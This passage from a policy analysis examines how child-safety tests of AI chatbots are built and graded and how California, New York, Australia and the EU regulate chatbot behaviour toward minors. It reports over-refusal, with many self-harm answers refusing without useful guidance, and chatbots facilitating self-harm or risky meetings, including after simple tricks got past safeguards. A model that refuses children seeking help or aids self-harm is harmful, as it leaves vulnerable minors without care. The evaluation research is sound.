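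Three other benchmarks cover different ages or countries. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) adapts prompts from tests designed for adults. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) covers all of childhood. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents QH-Bench, which is built around Chinese schools, families and apps.

| Benchmark | Ages | Material | Grader | Main limits |
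|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIDBench | 7–11 | 500 questions; 100 conversations of five turns | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | No direct check of scores against experts |
| Safe-Child-LLM | 7–12 and 13–17 | 200 prompts | People, on a 0–5 scale of refusal | Small; mainly measures refusal |
| SproutBench | 0–18, in three bands | 1,283 prompts | Qwen-2.5 | Mostly small, older models |
| QH-Bench | Chinese adolescents | 715 single questions; 100 conversations of four turns | Claude Opus 4.8 | Scripted user; no harmless requests |

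SproutBench deserves the least weight. The paper attributes the scoring to Qwen-2.5 in one place and to child psychologists in another. It describes 200 adapted prompts and 683 new ones, which add up to 883, not the stated total of 1,283. Its youngest age band also starts at birth, although children can't type questions until several years later.

In QH-Bench, more than half of each model's answers to questions about meeting strangers or online contacts in person partly or clearly made a risk easier to carry out. This was true of all 13 models, including the one with the best overall score on single questions, so a good average score can hide a serious weakness.

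### How many conversations are enough?

Suppose a chatbot fails in a proportion *p* of conversations about some risk, and each conversation is independent of the others. The chance that *n* conversations in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

| Clean conversations | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
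|---|---|
| 4 | about 53% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

KORA held four conversations per risk with each app, covering two age groups, so an app that passed all four on grooming could still fail such conversations more than half the time. The overall failure rates are much more precise. If the conversations are independent, the margin of error is about ten percentage points for each app's rate, which is based on 104 conversations, and about three points for the 47% rate across all the apps.

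The same caution applies to QH-Bench. The model that did best in its longer conversations failed six of the ten in which the user built up a relationship and then appealed to loyalty or secrecy. With so few conversations, that result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%.

Conversations in a test are often not independent, so a tester learns more from new scenarios than from repeats. Suppose a tester runs 30 scenarios ten times each, and the results for repeats of one scenario have a correlation of 0.5. By the usual formula for clustered samples, the 300 conversations give about as much information as 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or roughly 55, independent ones. A test with no failures would then rule out only failure rates above about 5%.

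Testers can make results more repeatable by setting the model to choose the most likely word every time, as Arif and colleagues did. But that shows only one of the many answers a child might get from an app that doesn't use this setting.

Even a low failure rate can affect many children. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*. If minors disclosed a crisis in 100,000 conversations a week, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 100 failures a week. Showing that the rate was no higher than 0.1% would take about 3,000 test conversations without a failure.

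### What to measure

Adding more conversations to a test cannot fix it if it measures the wrong thing. In *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*, Torney lists five questions that he says nobody in the field, including his own institute, has settled: what to measure and who decides, how closely a stand-in resembles a real teenager, whether the test covers the real product, whether to trust the grader, and what to do with a score.

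Deciding what to measure is partly a value judgement. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) describes a dispute over ChatGPT's Study Hours, when a parent can set the chatbot to guide a teenager through homework instead of answering it. The Youth AI Safety Institute counted it as a failure that teenagers could easily switch this off. OpenAI said it had designed the feature to be flexible after consulting education experts and teenagers. Both sides agree about what the product does, so a written standard could settle the argument, but more testing would not.

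*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only known risks defined in advance. In child safety, explicit abuse material has received most of the attention. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether models recognise risks, including grooming, manipulation and emotional dependency, before they become explicit.

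A crude test, such as one that gives a point for every mention of a trusted adult, can also reward dangerous advice. Some prompts in KIDBench suggest that a parent or relative may be harming the child. In a sample of 65 answers to such prompts, about a quarter sent the child to a parent or relative without specifying a safe one, and only 31% clearly recommended an adult outside the situation.

A chatbot that refused every request would never give a child dangerous instructions, but it would also fail to help a child who asked for help. When the models tested on KIDBench had no sign that a child was asking, 84% of their answers about self-harm included a refusal without adequate guidance. Jiao and colleagues use a scale partly because a clear warning to talk to an adult is more useful than "I cannot assist you with that". Tests should also include harmless questions, to identify chatbots that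 refuse too often.

### Whether simulated children resemble real ones

Under the federal lighter standard, a panel of real children tests lighters that are harmless because they contain no fuel. A conversation about suicide can't be made equally safe, so testers of AI systems need a substitute for the child.

In KIDBench's longer conversations, the child was played by another AI model, which the researchers had altered so that it would not refuse to act out sensitive scenes. Three people rated 100 of its messages and judged 70% clearly child-like, 26% slightly off and 4% not child-like. If these flaws occurred at random, about five in six conversations with five child messages would contain at least one flawed message. Most of the flaws were minor, though, and a chatbot might have answered a more child-like message the same way.

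A fixed script avoids some of this uncertainty. In QH-Bench, every model receives the same four messages, so differences in the results come from the models. But a scripted teenager carries on with the plan even after an answer that would have changed a real teenager's mind. A simulated child can respond to each answer, but then each model gets a slightly different conversation.

The Youth AI Safety Institute uses adults instead of children to test AI systems. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes researchers adopting teenage personas "from curious to vulnerable to provocative" on accounts registered to minors. They often repeat a prompt to see how the answers vary. Torney admits that a researcher with a test account "still isn't a teen living their life alongside the product".

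KORA likewise says that its simulated children may not talk the way real ones do, though experts checked the scenarios. Its tests are in English and set in the United States, but language can affect scores a great deal. In KIDBench, models scored significantly lower in Urdu than in English, and several small models did particularly badly.

### The model or the product

Most tests send messages directly to the underlying model, because this is cheap and easy to automate. But a teenager uses a product that may add instructions, filters, memory, crisis messages and parental controls. These can make the product safer than the model. They can also make it more dangerous, for example when a companion app instructs the model to be affectionate. In KORA's test of models, even two versions of GPT-5.2 differed, with the chat version scoring 12 points lower than the base version.

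KORA's test of apps covers more of the product. Its testers held conversations and also made 22 checks of each app's sign-up, settings, policies and safety features, comparing a child's account with an adult's. The apps generally looked safer in their settings than they proved to be in conversation. Eight of the 11 had no real way for a child to report abuse to an authority that could act.

Tests of real products lead to arguments about whether the conditions were fair. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers used more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's to discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour without triggering an alert. OpenAI told Fried that the testers ran much of this test before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. It also objected to the test of age prediction, in which testers using accounts registered to adults said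 repeatedly that they were 13 and ChatGPT never switched them to the teenage version. OpenAI said the system looks for several signals and can take up to two weeks, though it adds some protections in the meantime.

A standard could settle these disputes by specifying the waiting time, much as the crib mattress standard requires laboratories to wait 24 hours for a mattress to regain its shape. But it shouldn't simply adopt the delay the company prefers, because a child in crisis may need the alert in the first hour, and parents may reasonably expect it to work as soon as they set it up.

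Google has also disputed this kind of test. The institute ran more than 2,600 searches using child accounts with Google's SafeSearch filter turned on, and rated the AI answers an unacceptable risk. Google rejected the findings the same day, according to *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026).

### Whether to trust the grader

A language model can grade thousands of conversations overnight, but its grades are reliable for only some tasks. Bavaresco (2025) compared models with human raters on 20 datasets and found that reliability also varied with the property being judged and the raters' expertise. The study concludes that researchers should check a model's grades against human ratings before relying on them.

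Child-safety benchmarks vary in how well they check the AI models that judge answers. For SproutBench, three psychologists rated a sample of answers, and their agreement with Qwen-2.5 was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For KIDBench, the researchers compared seven possible judges with one another on 100 answers and chose DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was cheap, consistent and stricter than the others. But models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Another DeepSeek model scored highest of those tested when the questions contained no sign of a child. It may have given the best answers, or the judge may give higher scores to answers like its own.

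People also disagree about which answers are better for a child. When three annotators compared pairs of answers for KIDBench, their agreement was only 0.45. A judge model cannot closely match human opinion when people are this divided.

Grading errors matter most when failures are rare, as with the classifiers that developers use to filter teenagers' messages. Suppose a chatbot fails in ten of 1,000 conversations, and the judge catches eight of those but also wrongly fails 5% of the 990 good ones. The judge would report about 58 failures, or nearly 6%, when the true rate is 1%. Even a perfect chatbot would appear to fail 5% of the time. In tests for rare, severe failures, people therefore need to review every conversation the judge fails, and a sample of those it passes to estimate how many failures it missed.

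### What a score means

An overall score can hide a weakness that parents need to know about. Herlin's *How Product Builders are Using KORA to Make Their Apps Safer* describes an app, MyDD.ai, that scored 88.3% overall but only 61.9% on risks to a child's development. The Youth AI Safety Institute tries to prevent this by not averaging its ratings. It considers how severe and how likely each harm is, so one severe harm that happens often enough can decide the overall rating.

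That approach relies more on judgement, and the institute says its ratings are not "the mechanical output of a formula". Two laboratories could follow its method and reach different ratings, which would be a serious defect in a legal standard. A company could also reasonably ask how much it must improve to move from "unacceptable" to "high".

Tests of the same product can also appear to conflict. The institute found in October 2026 that ChatGPT generally did not give teenagers instructions for suicide or self-harm, but that it failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than one in four cases where testers thought it should have. In November the Center for Countering Digital Harm judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children harmful, and 82% when testers used simple tricks to get around its safeguards. The center says ChatGPT recommended ways to self-harm, according to Newsroom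 America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

Both sets of figures could be accurate. The groups may have used different prompts or definitions of harm, and OpenAI may have changed the product between the tests. OpenAI disputes the institute's findings and says its own figures show that ChatGPT gave crisis hotlines to under-18s more often during the period studied. But that increase does not show how many teenagers should have received a hotline message and didn't.

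*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* assessed 26 benchmarks and found that every one carried a significant risk of misleading its users in at least one respect, such as consistency or how long its results stay valid. KORA states that its score is neither a certification nor a measure of legal compliance. But Skolon, an education company, is adding KORA scores next to each model in its app, and schools may well read them as a seal of approval.

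### Conversations that last for weeks

Almost all of these tests are short. KORA's standard test has three turns, QH-Bench's conversations have four and KIDBench's have five. The conversations at issue in the lawsuits over teenagers' suicides were far longer.

In KIDBench, answers often got worse over five turns as a simulated child asked follow-up questions, though the stronger models stayed fairly stable. The decline came mainly from more stock refusals and less emotional support, rather than a general increase in harmful content. Telling the models the child's age raised their scores but did not significantly slow the decline.

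Human testers can hold longer conversations. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes sessions of 15 minutes, 30 minutes and an hour. Even an hour is short compared with months of regular use, especially if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations. KORA acknowledges that its short tests miss bonds that form slowly.

### When the company updates the model

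An outside laboratory's report on a toy stays useful because the factory keeps making the same toy, but test results for a chatbot can become outdated as soon as the company changes the model.

Newer models are not reliably safer. In Herlin's figures, OpenAI's scores rose by nearly 40 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, but the later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 scored lower. Google's Gemini 3 models scored below the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, and xAI's Grok fell by about 11 points over three consecutive releases. Only Anthropic's models improved steadily. Product changes can also make a system less safe. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that some of ChatGPT's protections got worse after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers.

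The obvious remedy is to repeat the test after every significant change. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% on each of KORA's 25 risks would take 7,475 conversations without a failure. Each conversation needs seven model responses, including two from the judge, for a total of about 52,000. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about ten times as many. Only automated testing is practical at that scale, since human testing is much slower. Torney says a full assessment by his institute can take weeks. An auditor working under a state law would also have to choose between fast automated tests and slower, more realistic human ones.

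A workable scheme would probably use both automated tests and human testers. The automated tests could check every update for sudden drops in safety, and the human testers could examine the actual product a few times a year or after a large drop. The company would also have to tell testers when it changed something, since outsiders may not notice.

### Training to the test

Companies will prepare for a test once it matters. Developers already change their instructions to the model and rerun KORA to see whether the score has improved. This is less useful if the model has merely learned the test and doesn't improve in conversations that the test doesn't include. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) describes how models that have seen test data during training do well on familiar tasks but fail on new ones of similar difficulty.

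KIDBench includes a small experiment in training to the test. The researchers used their judge's criticism to improve thousands of answers, kept the 22,097 that received full marks, and trained a model called KIDLlama on them. A second model that imitated the judge then scored KIDLlama's answers during further training. High marks from the original judge would prove little after that, so the researchers asked three people to compare KIDLlama's answers with those of the strongest rival, Qwen-3.6-27B, on 90 questions. They preferred KIDLlama in 60% of 270 choices, so at least some of the improvement was visible to people not involved in its training.

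Crib manufacturers also design for their test, which is acceptable because a crib that withstands 18,000 shakes is likely to withstand use by a toddler. Riegel's pyjamas passed their test but still burned, because the test did not resemble the conditions of a child at a stove. An open standard for chatbots could publish its rules and sample scenarios but keep the official test scenarios secret and replace them regularly. Companies would still know what they had to achieve, though they would have to trust the testers more.

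### Which rules testers can check now

Existing methods suit rules about specific words and features. Rules about a child's feelings or development are much harder to check:

| Rule | Can testers check it now? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Do not claim to be conscious or to love the child | Yes | Long conversations may give different results |
| Refuse sexual role-play with a known minor | Yes, for common failures | Ruling out rare failures takes thousands of conversations |
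| Give a working crisis contact after a clear disclosure | Yes | Testers must agree on what counts as clear |
| Alert a parent to a serious danger | Yes | The rule must specify the trigger and the time allowed |
| Warn a child who shares a home address | Yes | Few |
| Send the child to a suitable adult | Partly | The usual adult may be the danger |
| Notice distress that a child only hints at | Partly | Experts may disagree about the same message |
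| Avoid emotional dependence | No | It can develop over weeks |
| Avoid weakening a child's ability to think | No | Short tests cannot measure the effect |

Testers can already check some rules, such as the one on crisis contacts. KORA found that Meta AI had given a teenager with anorexia the number of a hotline that had been disconnected since 2023. A tester can find that failure by dialling the number. The Youth AI Safety Institute's minimum for detecting clear crisis disclosures is 95%, and 59 correct responses in a row would show, at 95% confidence, that a chatbot met it. If the chatbot missed one, testers would need 93 conversations in total, with no other misses.

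To find out whether a chatbot makes children emotionally dependent, researchers would need to follow real children over time or study records of how they use chatbots. Only the companies hold those records, and KORA has asked them to share anonymised data with independent researchers. Until researchers have this evidence, testers can look for warning signs, such as a chatbot that makes a child feel guilty for leaving, but they cannot say how many of these signs it takes to make a child dependent.

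## Which chatbot behaviours are already law

In 2026 California and New York passed laws that forbid specific chatbot behaviours with minors. Testers could check some of the rules now, such as the ban on claiming to be conscious, but others would be much harder to check, such as California's rule against encouraging a child to rely on a chatbot for emotional support. Neither law names a published behavioural standard, whereas the CPSIA named F963. But Common Sense Media sponsored, wrote or helped develop several of the texts behind the laws.

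### SB 243 and the bill Newsom vetoed

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, relied mostly on notices. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 13 October 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), and it took effect in January 2026. An operator must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and must have a protocol on suicide and self-harm. The law added three duties towards users the operator knew to be minors:

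- tell them that they are talking to an AI
- remind them at least every three hours to take a break
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images or telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct.

An operator that didn't know a user's age owed that user none of these duties, so it had little reason to find out.

The legislature also passed a stricter bill, AB 1064. The Assembly had first approved it by 59 votes to 12, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). The bill would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit exchanges with a child. Newsom vetoed it, writing that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, the California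 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports.

His concern was reasonable. Testing cannot show that a chatbot will never fail, and one that fails once in 1,000 conversations is still foreseeably capable of failing. A cautious company might have concluded that it could not offer its chatbot to minors at all.

### A ballot measure that never reached voters

Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, responded to the veto by proposing a ballot measure, which would let California voters decide on the law directly. The measure reused much of the bill's language and added a four-tier risk classification for children's AI products, safety audits and a right for harmed children to sue, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*.

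OpenAI backed a rival measure, the *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act*, which Hiltachk submitted to the state. CalMatters (2026) reported that it largely reflected existing law. Under both measures, whichever got more votes would prevail.

OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their ballot measures on 9 January 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) wrote the combined text, which required age assurance and independent audits, banned advertising targeted at children, and aimed to prevent emotional dependency and simulated romance. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064 months earlier, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. By merging, OpenAI avoided the risk that voters would choose Common Sense Media's stricter measure over its own.

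The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) would have rewritten the chapter that SB 243 had just added to California's code. In March a coalition opposed it in an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, an advocacy group, thought the measure had many loopholes and would be hard to enforce. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then halted the effort.

The critics objected to the use of a ballot measure as well as to its content. A legislative committee hears opponents and can amend a bill, but voters can only accept or reject a measure as written. Mistakes are also harder to fix, because California's legislature can normally amend a law passed by voters only if the law allows it or voters approve the change.

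### What Adam's Law requires

SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, covers many of the same issues. The committee's analysts wrote that it and a parallel Assembly bill sought to "build on the framework proposed in the initiative". The Senate passed an early version 39–0 in May (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2026). Newsom signed the final version on 10 September, along with restrictions on social media for teenagers (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

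Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. In their paper *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps, because it depends on what a system can do, not on how the company markets it. The law exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for educational use and employers that offer one only to staff.

Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. For apps, they will mostly rely on a signal from the device or app store that places the user in one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. Without a signal, as on many websites, they must use a method that meets the standard in the state's 2024 social media law. The attorney general's proposed regulations under that law would not let operators rely on a user's own statement of age.

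An operator that keeps minors out has few other duties. One that admits them must do much more from 1 July 2027, according to the final text, which CalMatters (2026) publishes alongside earlier drafts:

- **Risk assessment.** Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must assess how it could harm children and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. The harms include physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination.
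- **Public policy.** It must publish a child safety policy that explains its safeguards.
- **Crisis response.** It must refer children to crisis services. If it finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.
- **Default settings.** The chatbot must not carry information from one conversation into later ones or send push notifications. A child can use it for one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. (Users aged 16 and 17 can still reopen old conversations.)
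- **Behaviour.** It must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour.
- **Data.** It may not sell a child's personal information or use what the child reveals in conversation to target advertising, apart from limited advertising related to the current session.

The 14 kinds of behaviour include encouraging self-harm, claiming to be human and expressing romantic interest. Less obvious ones include diagnosing a child's illness, discouraging breaks, claiming a special understanding of the child and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. The "reasonable measures" test is easier to meet than the one in AB 1064, because one bad reply doesn't prove that the operator broke the law.

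The two-hour limit matches the default in Meta's settlement with the states, but it applies to every operator that admits children. Each operator counts only time spent on its own chatbots, so a child who uses three companies' apps could still chat for six hours a day.

Another provision, which could matter in court, applies when an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot. The operator must notify a parent where practicable, and must keep the relevant records for at least three years.

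### Audits and penalties in California

Independent audits start later than the other duties. The operator of a chatbot already on the market must have its first audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years. The operator also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification that its own risk assessment shows to be more dangerous.

The auditor examines whether the operator has adopted and followed policies that comply with the Act. The report must describe the tests the operator ran on its safeguards, but the Act does not require the auditor to test the chatbot or set a score it must reach. By contrast, an outside laboratory must test samples of a toy before the company can certify it.

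The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. The attorney general receives a fuller summary and can demand the report itself for cause, with reasonable redactions. The Act contains two versions of the audit section, both with the same timetable. Which one applies depends on whether AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors, takes effect by 1 January 2027.

California exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from audits until 2032. The CPSIA's relief for small manufacturers covers only those with yearly sales of up to $1 million, adjusted for inflation. California's much higher threshold probably exempts many specialist companion apps, although KORA found that companion apps did worse than education apps.

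Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm from a breach of the rules on crisis response, default settings, notices or behaviour can sue for damages, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. SB 243's minimum award of $1,000 per violation does not apply to these claims.

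The change from SB 243 to Adam's Law also seems to leave a six-month gap. SB 243's three special duties towards minors end when Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties don't begin until 1 July. In between, operators must still have a suicide protocol and tell users who might be misled that the chatbot is an AI, but California's companion chatbot law will no longer require them to remind minors to take breaks.

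### What changed before the vote

The bill changed considerably over the summer. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the June draft as too prescriptive and burdensome, and the final Act is easier on companies in several ways:

| | June draft | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Every year | Every two years, starting in 2029 |
| Attorney general's access | Full reports | Summaries, with full reports on request for cause |
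| Researchers' access to audit data | Yes, anonymised | None |
| Warning a linked parent | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm | For an imminent threat of self-harm, a warning or a direct way to reach a crisis line |
| Punitive damages | Yes | No |

An August draft also contained a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors. That duty would have let a court judge a danger that legislators had not thought to list, but the final Act does not include it.

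The list of forbidden behaviours, however, grew. The final Act covers four that do not appear in the committee's account of the June draft: romantic interest, claims of a special relationship, encouraging emotional reliance and encouraging a child to conceal use of the chatbot. California ended up with more detailed rules on behaviour but weaker ways to check whether operators follow them.

### New York's twelve unsafe features

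New York requires AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. That law took effect in November 2025 and applies to adults as well as children, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. A second law, S9051B, goes much further for minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, giving companies about nine weeks to prepare.

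The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve kinds of feature. A chatbot may not have a design feature that does any of the following:

1. suggests that it is human or alive, or has human emotions
2. implies a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority
3. presents output as its personal opinion or makes emotional appeals
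4. flatters the user
5. raises the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response
6. uses health or other personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before
7. deceives minors about its being a machine without feelings
8. simulates companionship or deceives minors in some other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation
9. promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug or alcohol abuse
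10. encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals or suitable adults
11. puts engagement ahead of its safety guardrails
12. produces or facilitates sexually explicit material.

The law applies to almost any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation. It exempts internal business systems, as well as customer service and research tools that cannot discuss other subjects. An operator may offer the forbidden features only to adults whose age it has checked by an accepted method, so an adult who declines the check should get the restricted version.

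New York's rules are stricter than California's because they cover features that break a rule "at any point" in an interaction, and they don't excuse companies for having taken reasonable measures. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, but the law does not specify whether a violation is a feature, an affected child or a single reply. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations with minors in New York and flatters the child in 1% of them. The maximum penalty would be $25 million if each of those 1,000 conversations counts as a violation, but $25,000 if the faulty feature counts as one violation.

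Some of the rules could also get in the way of good responses:

- A child tells a chatbot on Monday that she has thought about suicide, then asks on Tuesday how many pills are dangerous. The sixth rule appears to forbid the chatbot to use what she said on Monday. California's restriction on memory makes an exception for information needed to keep a child safe.
- A boy writes that nobody would notice if he disappeared. If the chatbot gently asks how he is feeling, it may break the fifth rule, depending on how a court reads "direct response".
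- A homework app calls its chatbot a maths tutor. That could imply a professional relationship.

Courts and the attorney general may avoid these results by reading the rules narrowly. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". In the same article, Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called the New York law the strongest of its kind in the country. Both may be right, since a law can be vague and also very strict.

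The original bill, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), was stricter than the final law in some ways. It would have barred a chatbot from calling itself "I" or "me" and let injured people sue. If a chatbot had encouraged a user to self-harm and the user then did so, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the harm unless the company proved otherwise. The final law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, but its rule on flattery is stricter. The original rule applied only when a chatbot put flattery ahead of the user's safety.

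### Other states

Twelve states, including California and New York, had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Hawaii's Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act was the latest. The laws differ widely, and some are not specifically about children:

| State | Year | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
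| Colorado | 2026 | Age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service |
| Washington | 2026 | Frequent reminders to minors that a companion chatbot is not human; measures against manipulation that prolongs an emotional relationship |
| Utah | 2025 | Disclosure and privacy rules for mental health chatbots, whatever the user's age |
| Maine | 2025 | Businesses may not let a chatbot mislead consumers into thinking it is human |

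Companies can reuse some of their work across states. Based on draft regulations in California and Colorado, Eichen and Leong expect largely the same methods of estimating age to satisfy both states. Finding one set of behaviour rules that satisfies every state will be harder. A chatbot that meets California's rule on excessive flattery could still break New York's, which bans all flattery.

### The same norms in three texts

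OpenAI's principles and the two state laws overlap most on sexual content and self-harm. The table compares them on six norms:

| Norm | OpenAI's rules for teenagers | California's Adam's Law | New York's S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Take extra care with requests to hide unsafe behaviour | Do not encourage a child to conceal use or get around parental controls | Do not encourage secrecy about conversations |
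| Claims to be human | Do not claim consciousness, or imply a body or feelings for the user | Do not claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion | Do not suggest being human, alive or emotional, even as a fictional character |
| Sexual content | No first-person sexual role-play, even if not explicit | No obscene or sexual abuse material; no romantic interest | No sexually explicit material |
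| Self-harm | Offer safer alternatives; urge contact with emergency or crisis services if danger is imminent | Do not encourage it; follow a crisis protocol | Do not promote or facilitate it |
| Flattery | No separate rule in the announced principles | None that is excessive for the context | None |
| Referral to adults | Steer the teenager towards trusted people offline | Do not discourage telling a suitable adult | Do not encourage avoiding help from a suitable adult |

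OpenAI's principles set a higher standard than either law for referring children to adults. California requires a referral to crisis services when a child may be in danger, but in less serious cases a chatbot can satisfy both laws without mentioning a parent or teacher. KORA's results suggest that referring children to such adults is a sign of a safer model. Legislators may have avoided a general duty to do so because the nearest adult is sometimes the person putting the child in danger.

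California's wording on sexual content may be the narrowest because it uses the word "obscene", which has a demanding legal definition. A sexual conversation can be unsuitable for a 13-year-old without meeting that definition. The separate rule on romantic interest would cover many such conversations, but perhaps not those in which a chatbot discusses sex explicitly without playing a romantic partner.

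### Where the wording came from

California and New York mostly wrote their own rules rather than citing or copying a published standard, with substantial help from the advocacy group Common Sense Media. The group sponsored AB 1064 and wrote the ballot measure behind Adam's Law. New York's bill built on the language of AB 1064, according to the California committee's analysts. The New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* describes the bill's sponsor as working closely with Common Sense Media and the state attorney general's office.

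There is little sign that either state copied OpenAI's principles. California's legislature passed AB 1064 about three months before OpenAI published them in December 2025, so the influence may have run the other way. OpenAI did affect California's law, but by backing the ballot measure as a political ally of its author rather than through its published principles.

The later additions to Adam's Law are harder to trace. Over the summer, two groups asked California to adopt parts of New York's bill, and the committee suggested aligning the two bills to prohibit simulated intimacy more clearly. OpenAI tightened its rules on romance and emotional dependence in August, while the California bill was still changing. The groups' request is a more direct explanation for California's additions than OpenAI's new rules.

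Adam's Law gives outside standards a small role. Operators must cite the public benchmarks they consulted for their risk assessments, and explain why if they relied on those benchmarks alone. Auditors must follow professional auditing standards, and the rule on disordered eating uses widely adopted clinical definitions. A company could therefore cite KORA's benchmark in its legal paperwork, but the Act does not require any particular score on it.

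California and New York have written norms for chatbot behaviour into law without test methods, whereas Congress made the toy standard's tests binding along with the standard. New York's attorney general can use regulations to expand the set of companionship features the state's law covers, but California's legislature would have to amend the law to change its list. Both laws also face constitutional objections that a rule for cribs does not.

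### Australia's registered codes

Australia's system is closer to the American toy process, because industry drafts a code that a regulator can make binding. Under the Online Safety Act 2021 it works as follows:

1. An industry body drafts a code for one part of the online industry, such as social media or app stores, and consults the public.
2. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, decides whether the draft gives the community appropriate safeguards.
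3. If it does, she can register it, and it then applies to every company in that part of the industry, including those that had no say in it.
4. If it does not, she can refuse it and write a binding standard herself.
5. If a company breaks a registered code, she can order it to comply. A company that disobeys faces penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

In 2023 the commissioner rejected two industry drafts on the most harmful illegal material and wrote her own standards, which took effect in December 2024. Industry therefore has reason to believe she will replace a weak draft. The 1981 test makes it harder for the CPSC to carry out the same threat.

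These codes already apply to chatbots. In September 2025 the commissioner registered a group of codes on material unsuitable for children. They took effect in March 2026 and cover AI companions as well as social media and app stores. They deal with pornography, extreme violence and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Services that present a high risk of exposing children to such material must use age assurance or other safeguards.

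The codes regulate kinds of content, so they address sexual content and self-harm but barely cover the other four norms in the table. A chatbot could comply with them while telling a lonely 12-year-old that it loves her and asking her to keep their talks private, as long as it avoids the restricted material. But the commissioner has other powers, and in October 2025 she required four companion chatbot companies to explain how they protect children.

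### Europe's harmonised standards

European Union law sets broad safety requirements for toys, and standards bodies supply the technical detail. The European Commission asks a body such as CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, to write a standard. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a toy that meets the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. The main series of toy standards is EN 71.

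Manufacturers do not have to use the standard, but they have a strong incentive to. A manufacturer whose toy follows harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements can check compliance itself. If the toy departs from those standards, or no suitable standard exists, the manufacturer must pay an independent body to examine it. The arrangement resembles a safe harbour, though authorities can still act against a toy that proves dangerous. Governments can also object to a weak standard, and the Commission can then withdraw that standard's legal effect.

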